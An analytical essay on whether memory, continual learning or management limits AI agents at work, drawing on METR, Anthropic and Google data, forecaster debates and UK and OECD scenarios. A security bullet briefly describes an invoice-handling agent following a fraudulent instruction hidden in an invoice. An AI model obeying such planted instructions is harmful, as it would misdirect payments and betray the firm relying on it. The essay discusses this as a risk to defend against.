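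A survey that METR (2026) published in May avoids the problem of tasks held back, but relies on people's own estimates. Technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate falls within the period of the original trial, in which experienced developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The trial measured speed rather than value, and it studied different people, but it is still a good reason to distrust the size of the survey's figures. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

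### How long agents work alone

Usage records show what people let agents do. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The median *turn* in Claude Code, meaning the work it does before returning control to the user, lasts about 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space. This hardly changed over several months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, but these turns reflect unusual users or unusual tasks.

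The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. They should have jumped with each new model if the models' ability were the only limit on how long they ran. Anthropic concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them. Users may have needed time to trust the agent and to learn which tasks to give it. Harnesses may also have improved steadily between model releases.

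METR's estimate of nearly five hours for one model's time horizon isn't directly comparable with the 45 minutes, because it measures how long the work takes humans, and an agent may finish the same work much sooner. Anthropic, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, also points out that METR tested models without users who interrupt or real consequences if something goes wrong.

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9% as users gain experience, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's study. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-turn session would rise from 40% to 61%.

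Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The records do not show what the corrections were about. Better memory would reduce the interruptions if users mostly supplied facts about their own project, but not if they mostly corrected bad reasoning.

### Human involvement at Google

AI companies are a useful case because they lack several common obstacles to using AI. Google, for example, has its own models and chips and does not have to send its code to an outside supplier. According to The Decoder, Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers reviewed this code. Agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than Google could have done a year earlier. Migrations suit agents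 well because the old program shows what the new one has to do.

About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of it.

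These figures are compatible because AI can write a piece of code after a person has decided what it should do. The 88% counts any human contribution, from a short instruction to a day of rewriting, so it does not mean that people do 88% of the work.

Human involvement this high at a company with so few external obstacles suggests that the agents' ability still matters, but the figure does not show which ability. A researcher may step in because the agent lacks information about last month's failed experiment, because it chose a poor design, or because company rules require a person to take responsibility for the change. Google could distinguish these causes by recording the reason for each intervention.

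DeepMind's position may also have changed since October. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it does not imply that people no longer direct the work.

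### Other explanations for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effect on the economy will probably take decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Firms have to change how they work, and they have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a large improvement in a model's memory could still take years to affect most workplaces.

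Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies, partly because individuals use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. This is a good objection where one person can adopt AI alone, as when a joinery's bookkeeper asks a chatbot about a tax rule. But the joinery has to change its procedures before an AI agent can pay suppliers.

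Several other obstacles would remain even if an agent remembered everything and responded instantly:

- **Liability.** The joinery's owner is responsible for a wrong tax return, whoever prepared it. The owner may therefore want a person to check everything, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper.
- **Security.** An agent that can read invoices and make payments might follow a fraudulent instruction hidden in an invoice. Limiting its access reduces the risk, but also the work it can do.
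- **Price and scarce computing.** A capable model may cost too much for routine work, or the provider may limit how much each customer can use at busy times.
- **Reorganisation.** The firm may have no way to review what agents produce, or may still divide work in a way that suits people.

The last of these may already affect software firms. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the success rate of software builds, which automatically assemble and test a program, has fallen to a five-year low of 70.8%. Programmers are producing more code, but less of it reaches customers. Firms may have expanded writing without expanding testing and review. Or the code may be worse, in which case the obstacle is reliability.

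### Is the obstacle ability or management?

Patel argued in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that large companies were holding back on language models because it is hard to get humanlike work out of them, not because managers were too "stodgy". He thought the main reason for this difficulty was that the models do not improve with practice.

His main evidence comes from his own business. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to build AI tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to promote, and rated the results five out of ten. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, because the model could not learn his preferences over time. He also found that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

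This is useful evidence because no cautious manager was limiting Patel's use of the tool. But it comes from one user, working with mid-2025 models on tasks that depend heavily on taste. It also combines the claim that ability matters more than management with the claim that learning on the job is the most important missing ability.

In a reply on the same page, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the argument but disputed the second claim. He thought that in most useful tasks, AI was limited by something other than learning on the job. In programming, for example, agents could not match people who had three hours for a task, usually because they were confused or managed the work badly. He allowed that learning might be the main problem in Patel's podcast tasks, but thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve it. If so, part of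 the obstacle was that nobody had turned a known method into an easy-to-use product.

Managers in the technology industry have since pushed for more use of AI. Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. This is evidence against stodgy management as an explanation in that industry, but it is little evidence about insurers or hospitals. Managers may also set targets because staff are changing their habits more slowly than they would like.

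The evidence from 2025 supports Patel's first claim better than his second. Developers in METR's study were free to use AI as they wished and were still slower, and the researchers found several problems with the tools besides missing knowledge. The case for the first claim has weakened as models have improved. Agents now complete far more paid projects to a professional standard than in 2025, and Anthropic's records suggest that users give them less independence than they could handle. Slow reorganisation probably explains more of the remaining gap than it did when Patel wrote, but none of these studies measures how much.

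Human expertise also remains useful when AI is available. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study in which 78 workers used AI on tasks outside their specialism. AI helped everyone equally with ideas, but workers whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts in that field at carrying them out. The experts may have contributed knowledge the model lacked or been better at spotting its mistakes.

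### Why national figures cannot settle the question

Economists can measure national productivity, but many combinations of causes would produce the same result. Roughly,

productivity gain = share of work AI can do × share of that work firms give it × saving on that work

The three economies in this table have different problems but the same gain. The figures are invented.

| Main problem | Work AI can do | Share of it that firms give to AI | Saving | Productivity gain |
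|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reorganise slowly | 40% | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| AI has poor memory and generalisation | 5% | 80% | 25% | 1% |
| Briefing and checking take too long | 50% | 80% | 2.5% | 1% |

Better memory would help the second and third economies but might do little for the first. The 1% alone is not enough to tell which economy it came from.

Employment figures also have several possible explanations. Steady employment among bookkeepers might mean that agents cannot do the work, that firms have not tried them, or that bookkeepers are still needed for other tasks, such as answering the phone. A fall might mean that agents have replaced people, but firms also stop hiring when borrowing becomes expensive or when managers expect better AI next year. Comparing occupations by how much AI could affect them accounts for some of the other causes, but it does not show which limit (memory,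 speed or generalisation) protects the remaining jobs.

Surveys of adoption are more direct evidence, but a firm may report using AI whether one employee uses a chatbot or an agent runs its accounts. A manager who gives "unreliable output" as the reason for not using AI may be describing an agent that nobody told about the firm's rules.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A better study would change one thing at a time within the same firm. The table lists what to change to test each explanation.

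| Possible obstacle | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Missing company knowledge | The same model with and without the firm's stored records |
| Slow responses | The same model at normal and high speed |
| Poor generalisation | The same task in common software and in the firm's own |
| Weak reasoning | Two models with the same records and tools |
| Liability | The same agent with and without insurance against its mistakes |
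| Security | The same model on a supplier's computers and on the firm's |
| Price or scarce computing | Teams that pay for use and teams with free, unlimited use |
| Slow reorganisation | Teams with old procedures and teams with redesigned ones |

Benchmarks such as *Learning on the Job* and Continual Learning Bench already make a comparison like the first one. Nobody appears to have published a randomised version run during a firm's ordinary work, with the same model and staff in both groups.

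A firm could randomly decide, for each task, whether the agent can read its accumulated notes, then record whether the result was acceptable and how long people spent on it. Everyone would have AI for every task, so developers would have no reason to refuse to take part or to hold back the tasks where AI helps most, which was the worst problem in METR's study. The recorded time would have to include briefing the agent, because an employee may type in whatever it is missing. The results could then be equally good with and without the notes, even if the notes saved people a great deal of effort.

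If the notes made no difference, either company knowledge was not the obstacle or the notes failed to capture it. A third group of tasks, each with the fullest briefing an experienced employee could write, could help to show which. If the briefings helped, the firm would need better notes. If they didn't help either, the agent probably needed knowledge that nobody could write down, or the problem was something other than knowledge.

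The trial would need many tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number in each group is about

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of acceptable results. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 384 tasks per group, and a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. The numbers would be larger still if many tasks came from the same few people. The joinery prepares only 12 sets of month-end accounts a year, so it could never run this test alone, but an accountancy firm with a thousand similar clients could do it within a month.

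## How long do forecasters expect these limits to last?

Forecasts of when AI systems will learn a job the way people do range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Most of the disagreement is about memory and learning. Khoja and Hiscott, for example, expect ordinary engineering to improve speed, but are least certain about when the gap in long-term memory will close.

### Patel's argument and his dates

Much of this debate responds to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Models can do some of this within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs but improved once the session included his rewrites. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

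Patel thinks that written notes cannot replace practice, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads these notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

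Patel concludes that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on the podcast that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could easily collect data on each task. Patel agreed that AI could do many of the tasks, but thought it could not hold the jobs.

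Patel gave no calculation for the 25%, and nobody can check it because progress did not stop. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the models of 2025 could have transformed the economy even without further progress, because firms would have reorganised their work to use what the models could do. Both could be right, since a technology can change most office jobs while eliminating fewer than a quarter of them.

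Patel also gave two dates on which he would accept an even bet:

- **2028:** AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes finding missing receipts and emailing people for invoices.
- **2032:** AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand a channel's audience as well as a human editor would.

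He considers both dates very uncertain. He also expects the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall after 2030, because developers cannot keep quadrupling each year the computing power they use for training. If AI has not learned to do this by the early 2030s, the wait could be much longer.

The tax forecast was a response to Bricken and Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, who expected that an agent could do a person's taxes on request by the end of 2026. Patel doubted this because an agent may have to work for two hours before its result can be scored for training, and because developers had few recordings of people using computers. He gives another reason in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page, whereas the same number can practise coding on identical copies of a program's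 code. Developers first have to build copies of such websites, which Patel expects AI to make much easier.

Mowshowitz thinks the tax problem is easier than Patel suggests, because developers can split a tax return into short steps for training and check each one. He would bet on earlier dates for both of Patel's forecasts. He points out that human accountants make mistakes too, and that his own once left out his city tax.

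### Can notes and context replace practice?

The saxophone is especially hard to teach through written notes because so much of playing is physical. The students in the comparison also start with no skill, whereas a model can already do accounting and lacks only the joinery's particular rules. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads the last player's notes. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement on repeated tasks showed that stored feedback can help a model in this position.

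Mowshowitz suggests simple remedies for several of Patel's complaints. Patel could start each session with examples of his past edits. When he and Claude Code improve a program, they could write the reason in a comment beside the code, so that Claude sees it and doesn't later undo the change. Mowshowitz had not tested these remedies, and examples don't always work, as Epoch AI found when it gave a model many of Epoch's own graphics.

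Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that continual learning, as Patel describes it, is a systems problem rather than a learning problem. He says users give models very little of what an employee would know, and their tools do not collect it. He reports an AI model's estimate that everything published on Interconnects comes to about 500,000 tokens. That would have fit in some context windows in 2025, but he had never tried putting it in one.

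Lambert expects larger systems with more context and better retrieval to become indistinguishable from systems that learn continually, even if they work differently from people. He compares this to aviation, where engineers built better aircraft without trying to make a bird. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives some support to this view by forecasting significant gains in usefulness from fairly simple improvements to harnesses.

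In his 2026 essay, Patel takes the argument for longer context windows seriously. If an employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep those six months in its window. His main objection is the memory this requires. Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model, uses 320 KB for each token in the window. What it keeps from training is far more compressed:

70 billion weights × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens = 0.075 bits per token

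The window therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. Patel thinks people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, and that this compression helps them apply what they learn to new situations.

Newer designs weaken the objection about memory. Lambert's 500,000 tokens would need about 164 GB at Llama's rate of memory use per token, but only about 16 GB at Inkling 2 Mini's. The stronger objection is that a model may not use a long window well. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may do worse when its context is longer than those it was trained on. Patel thinks this hints that skill at short tasks may not extend to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

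### Is the gap one of degree?

Greenblatt, who thinks other weaknesses often limit AI first, also disputes Patel's claim that training cannot resemble human learning. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, he suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning works similarly. AI systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he sees these as differences of degree, and both abilities are improving.

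A difference of degree can still decide whether a system is useful. If the joinery's owner corrects ten entries a month, a system that needs 20 corrections to learn a rule will learn it in two months, but one that needs 1,000 will take more than eight years. So Greenblatt could be right that the gap is one of degree, and Patel could also be right that it prevents AI from learning some jobs for now.

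They disagree less about dates. Greenblatt also expects drastic change around 2032, and doubts that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. He expects developers to compensate for inefficient learning by using more practice tasks and computing power, and by copying what one model learns to every user.

He also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the most efficient people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computation, these runs would quickly produce systems far more capable than people. But learning from few examples may need more computing power per example than a brain uses.

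### Could automated research solve the problem sooner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied on the same page that he roughly agreed with Patel about taxes. But he gave even odds that AI would have flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to program better than the best people by early 2028, and then to speed up research so much that advances that had seemed likely in 2032 would come by the end of 2028.

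In *AI 2027*, developers retrain a model every week at first, and later every day, on data that includes more and more of its own work. They replace this clumsy method with a better one once AI can help them find it.

The size of the speed-up that Kokotajlo needs is easy to estimate. If Patel's date means the end of 2032, about five years of research would remain at the start of 2028. To finish within a year, researchers would have to work five times as fast on average. Under Amdahl's law, this is impossible unless AI speeds up work that takes at least 80% of their time, since

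1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

even if that work becomes instantaneous. So far, the evidence from Google on whether AI has sped up its research as a whole is mixed. Research on continual learning may also be harder to speed up than other AI research, because researchers have to test whether a system still has a skill after a long period of other work.

Patel rejected the argument from automated research in December 2025 because he found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could discover the method that would give it that ability. This objection looks weaker now that models have proved open theorems without learning on the job. Researchers can also test a learning method on a computer. But unlike a checked proof, a learning method that passes its tests still has to work on jobs its designers did not foresee.

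### How hard is continual learning?

Amodei is more optimistic than Patel. In August 2025, he said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. In another remark that month, quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, he suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, or updating their weights while they work. Neither quotation includes the evidence. Amodei has access to unpublished research, but he also runs a company that benefits from confidence in its progress.

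Khoja and Hiscott think memory needs a breakthrough similar in scale to the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, and probably not one that reshapes the field. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) also argues that learning through a model's weights may be closer than people assume. But according to Transformer, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the field needed three to five more big papers. Behrouz, *Nested Learning*'s lead author, doubted that his own method would be enough.

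One candidate is *on-policy self-distillation*, which Patel describes in his 2026 essay. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has a long session of work in its context window, and the student doesn't. The student attempts a task, and training compares the two copies' predictions at each token. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = sum over tokens of D(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

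where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If this works, the student behaves as if it remembered the session, without storing a transcript. Nobody has to score the task, so the method could suit jobs that have no automatic test.

The student can learn only what the teacher has worked out, and it learns the teacher's mistakes too. Agents in Continual Learning Bench often formed a wrong belief early and kept it, and self-distillation could write such a belief into the weights. Changing weights has also required a lot of data so far. The code editor Cursor keeps training its autocomplete model while people use it, but the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns one narrow skill from them. The joinery's agent would have to learn many different things from one firm's data.

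Patel expects progress on continual learning to be gradual. In December 2025, he predicted that AI companies would release a partial version in 2026 but that reaching human level could take another five to ten years. He expected significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and AI revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but not the automation of all knowledge work. He also expected to have discovered by then that AI lacked other abilities.

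In his 2026 essay, he imagines what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. An AI would work with someone for a week, and if that person approved of the result, the developer would train what the AI had learned into the main model. He gives no probability for this, and it would fall well short of his 2032 standard.

### Forecasts compared with events

The table covers forecasts with a clear date, as things stood in early December 2026.

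| Forecaster | What the person expected | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Better management of a user's context | 2026 | Mostly correct |
| Patel | A partial version of continual learning from AI companies | 2026 | Partly correct |
| Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 | No public evidence of one |
| Douglas and Bricken | An agent that does a person's taxes on request | End of 2026 | No public test of the whole task |
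| Lambert | Learning from context that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 | Undecided, with early signs in games |
| Khoja | An AGI score above 95% | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 | Undecided |
| Kokotajlo | Flexible continual learning | 50% by end of 2028 | Undecided |
| Patel | A small firm's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 | Undecided |
| Patel | Learning a job as well as a person | 50% by 2032 | Undecided |

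Lambert's forecast for 2026 has been the most accurate, but it was also one of the least ambitious. Agents now revise their notes between sessions and carry over more of their reasoning, which helped GPT-6 Astra master unfamiliar games. Patel's forecast of a partial version is correct if products such as Anthropic's dreaming count, but these products improve an agent's notes, and Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough.

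Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. With less than four weeks left in the year, his prediction appears too optimistic. In August, Patel still described continual learning as not yet working. Tests of models from early 2026 found only modest gains from experience, although newer models may do better. Douglas did not specify a test for his prediction, so he could argue that good notes are a satisfying solution for repetitive work.

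Khoja's forecast is easier to judge, because a score above 95% requires real progress on memory. Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, and even a system with full marks on everything else would need more than five of those ten. The total score rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in about two and a half years, and at that rate it would reach 95% in late 2028. But none of those 30 points came from memory, so the trend only weakly supports the date.

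### How governments use these limits in scenarios

Governments also have to plan for the possibility that these limits last. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible versions of 2030 that civil servants can use to test policies. It gives no likelihoods for them and assumes no new action by the UK government.

| Scenario | How AI learns after deployment | Effect on the economy |
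|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Adapts a little but retains new skills poorly | Minimal uplift |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Modest uplift |
| Augmented Growth | Improves through stored knowledge and regular retraining | Boom, with people involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Much higher productivity, with widespread job losses |
| Take-Off | Learns continuously | Very rapid growth, with widespread job losses |

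In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current model designs reach their limits. AI still writes nearly all code and completes some tasks that would take an expert days. People remain better at open-ended work, negotiation and building relationships. Job losses mostly affect junior staff and people who do routine tasks.

GO-Science attributes the minimal economic uplift in Slow Burn to public opposition, unreliable systems, legal liability and firms that are slow to adapt. Better memory could make AI more reliable, but it would not remove the other obstacles. Poor retention of skills alone does not explain the weak uplift, because AI has the same abilities in Open Frontier, where capable open-weight models make it cheaper and firms use it more.

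*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a similar exercise published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four possible paths and scores several abilities on each. In the table, a memory score of five is roughly human level, and the last column gives the length of software task that AI would complete successfully in half of its attempts.

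| Path | Memory and learning in 2030 | Memory score | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Relies on notes and long context windows | 3 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Recalls key facts better but struggles to learn new skills | 3 | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Learns on the job to some extent, with help from databases and retraining | 4 | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Learns continually | 5 | More than a month |

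The paper also describes a version of "Progress continues" called "Forgetful AI", in which memory stays at three while creativity and self-monitoring improve. Social skills and problem-solving score a point lower because both depend partly on remembering people and past events. These systems can carry out multi-step tasks but tend to fail when they have to remember something that was not in their training. Of the OECD's versions, this one looks closest to the systems of late 2026.

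Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and considered all four of the OECD's paths plausible. The experts they consulted expected an outcome between "Progress slows" and "Progress continues". In software, AI has already passed the stalled path. GO-Science cites a METR estimate that models could complete 12-hour tasks by February 2026, three times the length that path gives for 2030.

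Neither exercise treats slow responses as a main obstacle. Both describe AI as faster than people at digital work, which is reasonable for programming but overlooks much of the trouble that delays cause with phone calls and machinery. The OECD does describe one scenario in which AI struggles to respond to social cues as they happen.

### What would change if continual learning worked?

After writing about when continual learning will arrive, Patel turned to its effects in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). It starts from the idea that a provider could combine what its model learns from all its customers. If the model learned to spot a supplier's duplicate invoices at one joinery, every other firm using it could benefit. The provider with the best model would attract more difficult work, learn from it and extend its lead.

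This is a change from December 2025, when Patel expected competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly and prevent one company from running away with the market. He also expected learning from customers to bring diminishing returns. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less. If the improvement followed a power law, the number of mistakes would be

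mistakes = c × N^(−a)

where N is the amount of experience, and c and a are constants. If a is 0.1, a provider with ten times as much experience as its rival makes 21% fewer mistakes. If a is 0.3, it makes half as many. Nobody knows the value for office work, so it is unclear how large an advantage pooled experience would give.

A provider that learns from customers also loses learning time when it delays a release. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. Patel expects competition to shorten such delays, because a rival with a slightly worse model could spend those four months learning from real work. Providers would then have less time for safety tests before release. He suggests that governments inspect providers every month or quarter instead of relying on a single check before each release.

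Switching providers would also become more expensive. Patel compares it to firing an employee who has spent months learning about the organisation. Suppose the joinery's owner would need 24 hours to teach a new agent what the old one knows, at a cost of $960. If the owner plans two years ahead, the current provider could charge up to $40 a month more than a rival before switching would save the owner money.

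How hard it is to switch providers depends on how the agent learns. If Lambert is right that context and notes are enough, a customer could give the same notes to another provider's agent. Knowledge stored in one provider's weights would be much harder to transfer, so learning through weights might make agents most useful but could also leave customers with the least bargaining power.

Patel expects firms to try to avoid this dependence, but they may have little choice. Providers could offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and withhold the best models from those who refuse. Large firms would have an advantage because they could afford a private version of the model. The joinery would probably have to choose between sharing its records and relying on more limited ways of learning, such as notes.
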